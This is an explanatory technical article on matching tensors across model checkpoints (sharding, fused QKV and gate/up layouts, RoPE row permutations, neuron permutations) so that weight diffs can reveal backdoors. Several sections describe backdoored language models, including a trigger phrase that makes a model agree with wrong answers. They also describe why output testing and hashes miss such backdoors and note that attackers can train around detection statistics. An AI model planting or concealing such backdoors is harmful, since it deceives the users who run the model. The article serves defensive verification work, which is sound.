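# Matching the tensors of two model checkpoints before comparing them: fused layouts, shards and weight symmetries

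## Why the same model can have different weight files

The developer of an open-weight language model publishes its trained parameters so that anyone can download and run it. The download is a checkpoint, a set of named arrays of numbers (tensors) that, together with a configuration file, defines the model. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that people who run models on their own machines typically use a copy that a third party has quantized, storing each number in fewer bits, rather than the developer's own files. Other people rename the tensors, merge them or split them to suit a particular program, and then upload the result.

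Someone who has the original release (the reference) and one of these copies (the candidate) may want to know whether only the format has changed. The most worrying change is a backdoor, which leaves the model's behaviour normal until its input contains a certain phrase, the trigger.

The obvious way to compare two checkpoints is to subtract tensors that have the same name and report the size of the difference. Size is usually measured by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, often as a fraction of the reference tensor's own norm. When the two files line up, the difference can reveal a backdoor's trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained triggers into small language models, then ranked the word pieces in the vocabulary using only the difference between each model's weights and a trusted reference, judged against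 the differences among a few clean models. The top-ranked word piece was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two architectures, though an attacker who knew the ranking statistic could train around it. Subtraction also assumes that row 17 of a matrix in one file belongs to the same neuron as row 17 of that matrix in the other, which may not be true of a converted copy.

### The parts of a transformer

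Nearly all current language models are transformers, and we need names for their parts to compare their weights. Below, capital letters are matrices and small letters are vectors or counts. Matrices multiply column vectors from the left, so each row of a matrix corresponds to one output coordinate and each column to one input coordinate.

| Symbol | Part | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| E | embedding | vocabulary × d |
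| g | RMSNorm gains | d |
| Q | query projection | hc × d |
| K, V | key and value projections | jc × d |
| O | attention output projection | d × hc |
| G, U | gate and up matrices | m × d |
| D | down matrix | d × m |
| Z | unembedding | vocabulary × d |

The model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token corresponds to one row of E, and that row is the starting value of the residual stream x, a vector of length d that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. RMSNorm is applied before each block. It divides x by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain from g to produce a vector u.

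The attention block computes queries Qu, keys Ku and values Vu, and divides them into heads of width c. Each query head takes the inner products of its query with the keys of the tokens so far, turns them into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the values. O maps the combined output of the heads back into the residual stream. In many models, several query heads share one key head and one value head, so the number of key heads, j, is smaller than the number of query heads, h. This is called grouped-query attention (GQA). Rotary position encoding (RoPE) groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The inner product of a query and a key then depends on position only through the distance between the two tokens.

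The feed-forward block computes D(s(Gu) ⊙ Uu), where s is a fixed function applied to each entry and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The block has m neurons, and neuron i corresponds to row i of G, row i of U and column i of D. After the last layer and a final RMSNorm, Z maps the residual stream to logits, one score for each possible next token.

### Three sources of difference

A layout change is a documented, exactly reversible change to how a checkpoint stores its weights. *Dynamic weight loading*, a documentation page from Hugging Face, which hosts many public checkpoints, describes such changes for the company's own software. It names Q in the first layer "model.layers.0.self_attn.q_proj.weight", while other files may hold Q, K and V fused in one tensor. The page lists an inverse for every operation, so splitting undoes joining, and a second transposition undoes the first. Cutting a checkpoint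 into pieces for several devices is also a layout change. In all these cases, a naive diff fails only because the names or shapes differ.

A function-preserving transformation is harder to handle because it changes the values at given positions in a tensor but may leave names and shapes unchanged. *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) defines an invariant as a series of operations on the weights that leaves the model's output the same for every input. The simplest example is reordering the neurons of a feed-forward block. Fernandez and colleagues wanted to give each recipient of a model a differently arranged copy so that the owner could trace a leak. Some quantization tools also rotate or rescale weights before rounding them, and a thief could transform the weights to hide where a model came from. In all these cases, the file may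 contain no record of the transformation.

Shuffling a matrix's rows changes a diff far more than fine-tuning does. In Khilar's experiments, a clean fine-tune (a further round of training on new data) moved a weight matrix by 0.06 to 0.11% of its norm. If two rows are unrelated and about equally long, the difference between them is about √2 times as long as either, so a thorough shuffle produces a diff of roughly 141%, more than a thousand times as much as the fine-tune. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, shuffled the feed-forward neurons in fine-tuned versions of four public models of about seven billion parameters. The cosine similarity between each model's weights and those of its base, which cannot exceed 1, fell by 0.934 to 0.993.

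What remains are real changes, which alter the function: further training, a deliberate edit to a few weights, and the rounding that comes with storing numbers in fewer bits. Rounding deserves a term of its own, since it is present in most honest copies. With θ for all the weights of the reference and θ′ for those of the candidate,

**θ′ = L(T(θ)) + Δ + ε**

where L is the layout change, T the function-preserving transformation, Δ the edit (fine-tuning included) and ε the rounding error. Any of the four may be absent. For a fixed permutation, rotation or set of scale factors, T only takes linear combinations of the weights, and L only moves them about. Undoing both therefore gives

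**T⁻¹(L⁻¹(θ′)) − θ = T⁻¹(L⁻¹(Δ + ε))**

and the right-hand side is the residual difference, the quantity that a checker actually wants to see. Permutations and rotations leave its overall size as it was, whereas rescaling can stretch some parts and shrink others. The equation offers no way to tell Δ from ε. Both are numbers added to weights, and separating them takes some knowledge of how large rounding errors ought to be and what pattern they follow.

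### An example with two neurons

For example, a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output could have a first matrix A with rows (1, 2) and (3, −1), and a second matrix B with the single row (5, −1). Each hidden neuron passes on its value if it is positive and zero otherwise. On the input (1, 1), the hidden neurons have values 3 and 2, and the output is 5·3 − 1·2 = 13.

Swapping the two neurons changes the rows of A to (3, −1) and (1, 2), and B to (−1, 5). The neurons now hold 2 and 3, and the output is still −1·2 + 5·3 = 13. The swap leaves the output unchanged for every input. If P is the matrix that swaps two coordinates and r is the function inside the neurons, the new network computes BPᵀ r(PAx). Since r treats each coordinate separately, r(PAx) = P r(Ax), and since PᵀP is the identity, the output is B r(Ax), as before. Yet the diff has a larger norm than the original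 matrix in both cases. It is 5.10 for A, whose norm is 3.87, and 8.49 for B, whose norm is 5.10.

| Candidate | Diff in A | Diff in B | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0 | 0 | 13 | 28 |
| Neurons swapped in A and B | 5.10 | 8.49 | 13 | 28 |
| Rows swapped in A only | 5.10 | 0 | 7 | 28 |
| Swapped in both, one entry of A raised by 0.1 | 5.16 | 8.49 | 13.5 | 29 |

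Swapping the rows of A but not the columns of B gives a different network, which outputs 7 instead of 13. Its total diff is still smaller than that of the harmless swap, so a checker who ranked these candidates by diff would accept the wrong one. The last line of the table shows a small edit combined with a shuffle. The edit adds only 0.06 to a diff of 5.10, too little to notice. Swapping the neurons back before subtracting leaves the edit as the only nonzero entry, 0.1.

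Quantities that a reordering cannot affect can be compared without matching the tensors first, but they cannot establish that two models are the same. The half-swapped A, for example, has the same entries, norm and singular values as the original. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, compare the shape of each matrix's spectrum (the spread of its singular values) to trace which models descend from which, because reorderings make naive comparison of weights unreliable. That is reasonable for tracing descent. Kumar and Najan (2026), in *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?*, prove that permuting only the columns of a network's last layer always preserves that layer's entries, norm and singular values. They also tested permutations on 60 small image classifiers. Permuting the neurons in both adjoining layers reproduced the outputs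 to within 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, but permuting them in the last layer alone changed accuracy by half a percentage point or more in 49 of the 60.

In the formula, the half-swap is entirely part of Δ. A matching program that chose the best-fitting row order for each matrix separately would count the half-swap as part of T, undo it, and report a perfect match. The program therefore has to apply the same permutation to everything that belongs to a neuron, which in a transformer means the rows of G and U and the columns of D.

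### What a file hash can settle

A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 condenses a file into a short string, and in practice two different files never share one. If the candidate's hash matches the one the developer published, the candidate is an exact copy and needs no further comparison. If the hashes differ, the files differ, but the models may still be the same. A match is also only as trustworthy as the source of the published hash. Tanveer (2026) observes in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that a checksum supplied with a malicious file is no evidence that the file is benign.

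Two checkpoint files can have different hashes even when their weights are identical. In Hugging Face's *Safetensors* format, a file opens with a header that gives the name, type, shape and position of each tensor. The header may also contain free-form notes and trailing spaces, so adding one space changes the file's hash without changing any weights. *GRAD* (2026), a paper on defending language-model agents, reports that removing identifying text from its checkpoints' metadata changed the file hashes but left the tensors exactly equal to the originals. Hashing the tensors separately helps with this. The tool in Debian's *gguf-hash.cpp* does so layer by layer for GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. But transposing a matrix or rounding a single entry still changes the hash, which doesn't indicate how much changed.

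A signature from the person who made the copy doesn't help much either. It proves who published the file, but a dishonest converter can sign a backdoored file too. Repeating the conversion and getting the same bytes would tie the copy to the original, and Liu and Tsai tried to find out how often that is possible. None of the 198 much-downloaded GGUF repositories they examined recorded everything their protocol required. For four of them, though, they supplied two settings missing from the model pages and could then reproduce the tensor data of 7 out of 8 files bit for bit on an ordinary PC processor. Where this works, it is better than any matching of weights, because it leaves no differences to interpret.

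### What testing the outputs can miss

People who convert models check how the result behaves. llama.cpp's *Model Conversion Example* instructs users to run the original and converted models, compare their logits, and, after quantization, measure perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts ordinary text. It also warns that harmless numerical differences can make the logits disagree, so a strict test would reject some correct conversions. These checks are good at catching faulty conversions but are much weaker evidence that two models are the same, because, as *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026) notes, equal loss on held-out text does not imply equal functions.

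The two-neuron network has this problem. On the input (3, 2), both neurons have the value 7, so the half-swapped network still gives the correct output, 28. It also gives the correct output, 0, on any input that turns both neurons off, such as (−1, 0). In 8 of Kumar and Najan's 60 classifiers, permuting only the last layer changed no predictions on 10,000 test images.

Someone who plants a backdoor deliberately keeps the model's behavior normal on ordinary prompts. One of Khilar's triggers is the phrase "Quartz ledger:", which makes the model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggests. Without the phrase, the backdoored models answer about 88% of the test questions correctly, as they would have without the backdoor. The phrase is four tokens long, and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ strings of that length. If each test prompt has a chance p of setting off a backdoor,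 then n independent prompts find it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a billion random four-token prefixes would include this phrase with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) found that repeating one prompt does no better unless that prompt already overlaps with what sets the backdoor off. Tanveer inserted a backdoor into Phi-2 by changing about 5,600 of its 2.78 billion parameters, or 0.0002%, and on eight ordinary test prompts the altered model's most likely next token was the same as the original's at every position.

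Searches need not be random. According to Khilar's review of earlier work, the best scanner that runs the model detects 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. Some methods sample text freely from the model, hoping it will reproduce its poisoned training examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a trial of this on a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter. One of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and comparison with a second model made that sample stand out.

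Comparing two models by their outputs also has a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without the secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered versions disagree, even if they can query both freely. The paper's second construction, for certain simple networks, also withstands inspection of the weights, but in that case the inspector doesn't have the original weights for comparison. A checker who has both sets of weights in matching order can see that numbers have changed without guessing the backdoor's trigger.

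## Rebuilding whole tensors from fused, split and sharded files

The layout change L is the easiest term to undo in θ′ = L(T(θ)) + Δ + ε, because it was made by a program that has usually been published. A checker can look up how the converter renamed, cut and joined the tensors, then reverse those steps, starting with the last. Converters do the same when they run in the opposite direction. MaxText, Google's training library, keeps its operations on a Llama model's query matrix in a list and reverses the list to convert back, as Google's *Source code for maxtext.experimental.agent.ckpt_conversion_agent.ground_truth.llama3* (2025) shows.

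The checker has to try the rule on the candidate file itself, because source code only shows what a converter should do, not which version the uploader ran or whether anyone edited the file afterwards. If the rule is right and nothing else has changed, the rebuilt tensors equal the reference's exactly.

### Names and orientation

Most renaming is trivial. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models, changes the old name "LayerNorm.gamma" to "LayerNorm.weight" for every model. But some names mean different things in different models. *Source code for olmo_core.nn.hf.convert*, part of OLMo Core, the training code for the OLMo models, maps "post_attention_layernorm" to three different norms. In Llama and Qwen3 models, it is the norm before the feed-forward block. In Gemma 3, it is an extra norm after attention. For other models, the default is the attention block's own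 norm. All three are vectors of length d, so a shape check would not catch a mix-up. The checker has to read the model type from the configuration file before matching any names.

Some programs store a matrix with one row per output, others with one row per input. The shape shows which orientation was used unless the matrix is square, as Q often is. For example, with d = 4096 and 32 heads of width 128, hc is also 4096. NVIDIA's *bridge.models.conversion.param_mapping* documents the rules of Megatron Bridge, which converts between Hugging Face's format and that of Megatron, NVIDIA's training software. Its routine for expert weights can detect a transposition from the shape, but the documentation warns that this is ambiguous for square matrices and says to specify the transposition explicitly for them. Megatron Bridge also lets a rule reorder the axes of a tensor, and according to the documentation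 it applies the same reordering in both directions. This works for a transposition, which undoes itself, but not for a rotation of three axes, because applying it twice doesn't restore the original order.

### Joining tensor-parallel shards

A model too large for one device has to run on several, and software often splits individual matrices across them. Each device then holds one piece of each split matrix, called a tensor-parallel shard, and a checkpoint saved from such a run may consist of these shards.

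A matrix W can be split across devices by rows or by columns. In a column-parallel layer, each device holds some of W's rows. With two devices and W₀ stacked on top of W₁, the product Wx is W₀x followed by W₁x, so each device takes the whole input and computes part of the output. In a row-parallel layer, each device holds some of W's columns. Then W = [W₀ W₁], the input splits into x₀ and x₁, and Wx = W₀x₀ + W₁x₁, so the devices have to add their results. The names seem backwards because they come from writing the product with the input on the left, which transposes the matrix.

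Column-parallel and row-parallel layers work in pairs. When G and U are column-parallel and D is row-parallel, each device computes the values of its own neurons and holds the columns of D that multiply those values, so the devices combine their results only once, at the end of the block. Attention works the same way, with heads in place of neurons.

The axis therefore depends on the tensor. Meta published its larger Llama models in shards, eight of them for the 70-billion-parameter version. Hugging Face's converter for these models, in a copy that the GitHub user monk1337 posted in 2024, joins them as follows:

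| Part | Llama name | How to join the shards |
|---|---|---|
| Q, K, V | wq, wk, wv | stack the rows |
| O | wo | side by side |
| G, U | w1, w3 | stack the rows |
| D | w2 | side by side |
| E | tok_embeddings | stack the rows in Llama 3, side by side in earlier versions |
| Z | output | stack the rows |
| g | attention_norm, ffn_norm | take one copy |

The line for E shows that even releases from the same developer may need different rules. Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for its models, likewise finds the axis by looking up each tensor's name in a list.

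Every device holds a complete copy of the norm gains. The Llama converter keeps only the copy in the first shard, and Megatron Bridge exports only the first device's copy. Both would therefore drop an altered copy in any other shard, although a program that ran the shards directly would use it. A checker should compare all the copies before discarding any.

Joining shards along the wrong axis normally gives the wrong shape, which is easy to notice. The error can go unnoticed if the software also transposes tensors to make them fit. NVIDIA gives the example of a 4096 × 1024 matrix split across four devices into 1024 × 1024 shards. Placing the shards side by side gives a 1024 × 4096 matrix. Automatic transposition would then produce the right shape, 4096 × 1024, but each of the four blocks would be transposed.

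The shape also doesn't show whether the shards are in the right order. File names may help. The conversion tool for Amazon's AI chips writes names such as "dp_rank_00_tp_rank_07_pp_rank_03.pt", where "tp" numbers the slices of each matrix and "pp" numbers the groups of layers. In the example in AWS Neuron's *Checkpoint Conversion*, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with 32 layers becomes 32 files (8 slices × 4 groups of layers). Some formats record each shard's position, so the order doesn't have to be guessed. NVIDIA's *dist_checkpointing package* can save a checkpoint from one arrangement of devices and load it into another. According to NVIDIA's guide to the library, this works because each device's tensor carries its offset within the full tensor.

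### Splitting fused gate and up matrices

Many programs store G above U in one fused tensor so that a single multiplication computes both. With four neurons, its rows are

**[G0 G1 G2 G3 | U0 U1 U2 U3]**

Neuron 0 uses both row G0 and row U0, so the two rows have to be on the same device. Cutting this tensor in the middle would separate them, with all of G on one device and all of U on the other. Transformers and Megatron Bridge both cut G and U separately and then pair up the pieces. The first device gets [G0 G1 | U0 U1] and the second gets [G2 G3 | U2 U3].

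A checker who stacks these shards like slices of an ordinary matrix gets

**[G0 G1 U0 U1 G2 G3 U2 U3]**

This has the right shape, but four of the eight rows are in the wrong place. If the rows are unrelated and about equally long, the norm of the diff is about equal to the tensor's norm. The converter cut the parts before it fused them, so the correct procedure is to split each shard in half before stacking the G halves and the U halves.

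### Splitting fused query, key and value matrices

Fused attention tensors come in at least two row orders. A small model with 4 query heads, 2 key heads, 2 value heads and head size 2 has 8 query rows, 4 key rows and 4 value rows. The plain order puts all the queries first:

**[q0 q1 q2 q3 | k0 k1 | v0 v1]**

Under grouped-query attention, q0 and q1 share k0 and v0, while q2 and q3 share k1 and v1. The grouped order keeps these together:

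**[q0 q1 k0 v0 | q2 q3 k1 v1]**

Megatron uses the grouped order, which NVIDIA says makes the matrix multiplications more efficient. This order also suits sharding, because cutting the tensor after row 7 leaves each device with two query heads and the key and value they use. Both orders are in use, and Megatron Bridge has a separate rule for importing fused tensors in the plain order.

Either way the tensor has 16 rows, so a shape check passes. The loop in the source code, NVIDIA (2025), takes the query heads of one group, then their key head, then their value head, and moves on to the next group. For the small model, this gives the following index map, counting from 0:

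| Grouped rows | 0–3 | 4, 5 | 6, 7 | 8–11 | 12, 13 | 14, 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | q0, q1 | k0 | v0 | q2, q3 | k1 | v1 |
| Plain rows | 0–3 | 8, 9 | 12, 13 | 4–7 | 10, 11 | 14, 15 |

Only 6 of the 16 rows are in the same place in both orders. If the rows are unrelated and have equal norms, the other 10 produce a diff with a norm about 112% of the tensor's own (√(20/16)), even though no values have changed.

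For any model of this kind, let n = h/j be the number of query heads per key head. Let i be the number of the group, a the number of a query head within its group, and t the coordinate within the head. Then the positions are:

| Row | Plain position | Grouped position |
|---|---|---|
| Query head a of group i | (i·n + a)·c + t | i·(n + 2)·c + a·c + t |
| Key head i | (h + i)·c + t | i·(n + 2)·c + n·c + t |
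| Value head i | (h + j + i)·c + t | i·(n + 2)·c + (n + 1)·c + t |

To recover the plain order, the checker applies the inverse of the map that grouped the rows, reading grouped rows in the order 0–3, 8–11, 4, 5, 12, 13, 6, 7, 14 and 15. Applying the forward map a second time would restore four of the ten displaced rows and leave six in the wrong place, which could easily look like a partial edit.

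All of these positions depend on h, j and c, so the checker must read them from the configuration file. Dividing the tensor into three equal parts works only if there are as many key heads as query heads. Hugging Face's documentation illustrates its splitting operation with this equal division, which would fail under grouped-query attention. Some models attach a gate to the output of attention, and for these NVIDIA's loop inserts the gate's rows between the queries and the key of each group. The order of the coordinates within a query or key head may also differ, because programs differ in which coordinates they pair for RoPE.

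### Unstacking experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts. A matrix called the router determines which few experts process each token. Each expert has its own G, U and D, which a checkpoint may store as separate matrices or stack into one three-dimensional tensor.

Models in the same family can use different layouts. *Transformers v5 MoE Weight Loading*, from the documentation of the VeOmni training framework, surveys the Qwen models. Qwen3's checkpoints have separate m × d matrices for each expert, where m is now the number of neurons in one expert. Qwen3-VL fuses and stacks G and U into a tensor of shape experts × d × 2m, whereas Qwen3.5 uses experts × 2m × d. OLMo Core instead places the experts' matrices side by side and transposes the result, so the stack has only two dimensions.

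The numbering of experts can also change when they are split across several devices. In NVIDIA's example, two devices hold four experts each, so expert 0 on the second device is expert 4 of the whole model. Each router output belongs to a particular expert, so misnumbering the experts also pairs them with the wrong router weights.

Stacking can also cause tensors to go missing. A checkpoint that spans several files comes with an index of which file holds which tensor. If someone trains a Qwen3 model in VeOmni and saves it using the original index, that index still lists the separate experts' names. According to VeOmni, the saving code would drop the fused expert tensors unless the index is updated. These tensors hold most of the weights in a typical mixture-of-experts model, so comparing only the tensors that two such checkpoints share could miss most of the weights.

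### Removing padding and repeated heads

Training software adds unused rows to E and Z so that the rows divide evenly among the devices. An older version of NVIDIA's *Megatron Bridge Conversion Technical Details* shows a setting for this, "make_vocab_size_divisible_by". If it is set to 128, for example, E and Z have 32,128 rows for a vocabulary of 32,003 tokens.

The checker can cut off the 125 extra rows but should inspect them first. At d = 4096 they hold 512,000 numbers, which an honest converter would usually fill with zeros or some other simple pattern. Padding in Z can also affect the output. A row of zeros gives its nonexistent token a logit of 0, so a program that doesn't drop this logit assigns the token some probability.

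Key and value heads raise the opposite problem when there are fewer of them than devices. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has 64 query heads and 8 key heads. On 8 devices, AWS Neuron gives each device 8 query heads and one key head. On 16 devices, it gives each device 4 query heads and copies each key head to two devices. Joining all 16 shards then produces 16 key heads, while the reference has 8. The checker should confirm that the two copies of each head are identical and keep one. If they differ, query heads that should share a key head are using different ones, which a change of layout cannot explain.

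A checker has to know the number of copies, among other settings. In AWS Neuron's tool, this setting is "kv_size_multiplier", and other settings control the number of shards, the number of layer groups and whether to fuse Q, K and V. If the uploader doesn't publish these settings, the checker can often work them out from shapes and file names, or try the few plausible values.

### Using a converter's rules as a specification

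Older converters are often scripts that rearrange tensors line by line. More recent ones separate the rules from the program that applies them. In version 5 of Transformers, each rule in the WeightConverter class consists of source names, target names and a list of operations. These operations can join tensors or split them into equal parts, stack or unstack experts, transpose, and reorder rows for RoPE, and each has a listed reverse. Developers can write custom operations for anything else, but each one needs its own reverse for the model to save and reload correctly.

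Transformers applies these rules while it loads a file. It renames each tensor, collects those that belong to the same rule, decodes any quantized weights, and runs the operations in order. When it saves the model, it reverses the operations to restore the original format. The tensors in memory can therefore have different names and shapes from those on disk, even if the user has converted nothing. Someone who compares a downloaded file with a loaded model may see differences that arose during loading.

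Megatron Bridge has a rule for each Megatron parameter. NVIDIA's *Megatron Bridge Conversion Technical Details* reproduces the code for Qwen3, in which the rule for any layer's fused attention tensor names the three Hugging Face tensors it comes from. The rule includes a function for each direction of conversion, and these functions also split and join shards. The program handles one parameter at a time and never loads the full Hugging Face model. A checker can also compare very large models one parameter at a time, without holding both in memory.

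Such rules can serve as a specification because they fix where every number in the source ends up. The checker can run them backwards on the candidate and ask for an explanation of anything left over. Rules that a program executes are also more reliable than written descriptions of them. For example, the comments in Hugging Face's documentation for Mixtral give the stacked G and U matrices the shape 8 × 4096 × 14,336 each, and the operation joins them along the middle axis. The result should then be 8 × 8192 × 14,336, but the comments give 8 × 4096 × 28,672. If the comments swap the last two axes, the operation matches VeOmni's description of the layout in Transformers, which is experts × 2m × d. A checker who relied on the comments would split the tensor along the wrong axis.

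The simplest way to apply the rules is to load both checkpoints through the same library and subtract the results. This is a sensible first step because it handles most names, fused tensors and stacks automatically. But the checker then has to trust the library, which can hide real differences between the checkpoints. Transformers fills in missing tensors with newly initialized values, and its report of missing and unexpected names is the only sign that it has done so. Megatron Bridge starts from the names that Megatron expects and fetches only the tensors its rules refer to. Qwen3 has no bias vectors in its attention projections, so if someone added some to a Qwen3 file, Megatron Bridge would never read them, though another program might. If the number types differ, Megatron Bridge also casts the weights to Megatron's type, with a warning. Casting 32-bit weights to 16 bits can erase small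 changes before the comparison.

Using a second library gives some protection against mistakes in the conversion rules, provided that someone else wrote its rules. OLMo Core and Megatron Bridge each have their own table for Qwen3. Another NVIDIA library looks up the rules in Transformers, so it would repeat any mistake in them. The checker should record the library's version, since the rules can change between releases.

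### Conversions that change the numbers by a known rule

Some converters rescale weights as well as rearranging them. Attention normally divides the inner product of a query and a key by √c before turning it into an attention weight. MaxText's conversion for Llama models builds this division into the model's weights, dividing Q by √c on import and multiplying it by √c on export. For c = 64, a naive diff of Q is then 88% of its norm, although the model computes the same function. In the formula, this scaling is part of T rather than L, but the factor is known, so the checker doesn't have to search for it. When quantization tools rescale weights, the factors are often unknown and a search is needed.

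Whether MaxText's scaling reverses exactly depends on the head size, c. For c = 64 the factor is 8, a power of two, so dividing by it changes only the exponent of a floating-point number and loses nothing. For c = 128 the factor is about 11.31. Google's code multiplies in 32-bit precision and then rounds back to the weights' previous type. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit type with eight significant binary digits, there are 128 numbers from 1 up to 2. Importing and re-exporting them shifts 22 by one step. For example, 1.4296875 becomes 1.421875. The proportion is the same between any two successive powers of two, so about a sixth of possible values would change even if nobody had edited the weights.

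The checker can avoid this by converting the reference into MaxText's format and comparing the two there, rather than converting the candidate back. Both have then gone through the same rounding, so an unmodified copy should match bit for bit.

Some checkpoints store norm gains with an offset. Gemma 3's checkpoints store each gain minus 1, so a stored 0 means a gain of 1, and OLMo Core adds the 1 when it imports the model. Megatron Bridge has a rule that subtracts 1. In bfloat16, subtracting 1 is exact for any gain from 0.5 up to 256, but adding 1 can lose information, because a stored 0.001 rounds to a gain of exactly 1. Here too it is safer to repeat the original conversion on the reference than to reverse it on the candidate.

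### A checklist for the rebuilt tensors

1. **No unexplained tensors.** Every name in either file should fall under a rule, and so should every extra row. Some additions have an innocent explanation. The Llama converter, for example, writes out a table of RoPE frequencies that it computes from the configuration, and a checker can recompute it. The same name should not appear in two files of one checkpoint. Google's own comparison tool, in Google's *Source code for maxtext.checkpoint_conversion.compare_hf_ckpt* (2025), would keep whichever copy finished loading last.

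2. **Every source element used exactly once.** To test this, the checker can fill the reference's tensors with serial numbers instead of weights, run the conversion with casts and arithmetic switched off, and see where the numbers land. Apart from padding and declared copies, each should turn up once. The numbers should be 64-bit integers. A 32-bit floating-point type counts reliably only up to 16,777,216, which is the number of entries in a single 4096 × 4096 matrix.

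3. **A bit-exact round trip.** Converting the reference to the candidate's layout and back should restore the same bytes, except where a known numeric rule rounds. This is the first test that NVIDIA's developers run on new conversion rules, according to skills.sh's *Parity Testing for Megatron Bridge*. They then repeat it across several devices and compare logits. The logits matter because a wrong rule can pass a round trip. A converter that used the plain order where the model expects the grouped one could undo its own mistake perfectly.

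4. **No tolerance without a reason.** By default, Google's tool accepts a weight of 0.02 in the reference if the candidate has anything from 0.0099 to 0.0303. That is enough to catch a badly garbled conversion. But clean fine-tunes like Khilar's change the weights so little that a test this loose would very likely pass them as exact copies. If the candidate has the same number type as the reference and the rules involve no arithmetic, the residual difference should be zero.

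## The reordering of query and key rows for rotary position encoding

Meta's and Hugging Face's files for the same Llama model contain the same numbers, but subtracting any query or key matrix in one from its counterpart in the other leaves a difference whose norm is about 140% of the matrix's own. The rows are in different orders because the two companies' programs pair up different coordinates for RoPE. A converter therefore has to reorder the rows of Q and K when it moves a model from one program to the other, and neither the names nor the shapes of the tensors show which order a file uses. llama.cpp follows Meta's order for Llama models, so a correct GGUF copy differs from the Hugging Face release in the same way.

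### Two ways to store the pairs

Programmers often treat each of the c/2 pairs that RoPE rotates in a head as a complex number with a real part r and an imaginary part i. With four pairs, the two storage orders are

**interleaved: [r1 i1 r2 i2 r3 i3 r4 i4]**

**half-split: [r1 r2 r3 r4 | i1 i2 i3 i4]**

Meta's code expects the interleaved order and Transformers expects the half-split one, as a participant explains in the Hugging Face forum thread *Why llama weight in huggingface need to do permute on wq/wk*. The names for these orders vary. The blog post *deepseek rope* uses "GPT-J style" for interleaved and "GPT-NeoX style" for half-split, after two older language models. Google calls the half-split order "concatenated" in MaxText's code, and Modular implements it in a class named *TransposedRotaryEmbedding*. *RoPE* (galopy, 2025) explains the Llama and Hugging Face versions.

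Some users have taken the half-split order for a bug. In *Is LLaMA rotary embedding implementation correct?*, reminisce noticed that a function in Transformers turns [1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6] into [−4, −5, −6, 1, 2, 3], but expected [−2, 1, −4, 3, −6, 5]. Both results rotate three pairs by a quarter turn, but they pair the numbers differently. reminisce later concluded that either form is valid as long as training and inference use the same one. The results agree if the input is first put in half-split order, [1, 3, 5, 2, 4, 6]. The function then returns [−2, −4, −6, 1, 3, 5], which is the expected result in that order.

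The same argument works for any angle. Let P be the matrix that puts one head's coordinates into half-split order, and let Rₜ be Meta's rotation at position t. The Transformers rotation is then PRₜPᵀ. If the converter replaces a head's query q by Pq, the rotated query is PRₜPᵀPq = PRₜq, and the key k of another token, at position t′, becomes PRₜ′k. Their inner product is

**(PRₜq)ᵀ(PRₜ′k) = (Rₜq)ᵀ(Rₜ′k)**

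because PᵀP is the identity. The attention weights stay the same. RoPE never rotates the values, so V and O need no reordering. The converter code in the forum thread accordingly reorders Q and K and copies the layer's other matrices and its norm gains unchanged.

Reordering the query and key rows preserves a model's output only if the program that runs it changes too, whereas swapping feed-forward neurons preserves it in any program. If llama.cpp reads a file's rows as interleaved when they are half-split, the model breaks. The checker therefore has to find out which order the candidate's program requires for that model. Knowing the library isn't always enough. According to *deepseek rope*, Hugging Face's code for DeepSeek models leaves the stored weights interleaved and reorders the queries and keys while the model runs.

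### The permutation and its inverse

To go from interleaved to half-split order, the converter reshapes the matrix, swaps two axes and flattens it again. For a matrix W with a given number of heads, the formula is

**W.view(heads, c/2, 2, d).transpose(1, 2).reshape(heads·c, d)**

With a head size of 8, the first step arranges rows 0 to 7 as the four pairs (0, 1), (2, 3), (4, 5) and (6, 7). Transposing this 4 × 2 grid gives a 2 × 4 grid with 0, 2, 4, 6 in its first line and 1, 3, 5, 7 in its second. Reading this grid line by line gives the row order [0, 2, 4, 6, 1, 3, 5, 7].

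It would be easy to assume that the same formula undoes itself, as a transposition of a square matrix does. It doesn't:

| Times applied | Order of the rows |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 |
| 1 | 0 2 4 6 1 3 5 7 |
| 2 | 0 4 1 5 2 6 3 7 |
| 3 | 0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 |

In general, place p receives the row from place 2p mod (c − 1), except that the last row stays where it is. After k applications the multiplier is 2ᵏ, so the original order returns once 2ᵏ − 1 is divisible by c − 1. This takes three applications for a head size of 8, six for 64, 36 for 96 and seven for 128. The only head size above 2 that takes two applications is 4, so a programmer who tested the code on a toy model with four rows per head could wrongly conclude that the reordering is always its own inverse.

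The true inverse swaps the two middle sizes in the first step:

**W.view(heads, 2, c/2, d).transpose(1, 2).reshape(heads·c, d)**

llama.cpp's *convert_legacy_llama.py* uses this version to turn Hugging Face's order back into Meta's. A checker who applied the forward formula a second time instead would still have 126 of every 128 rows in the wrong place. The diff would be as large as before, and the checker might reject the right explanation.

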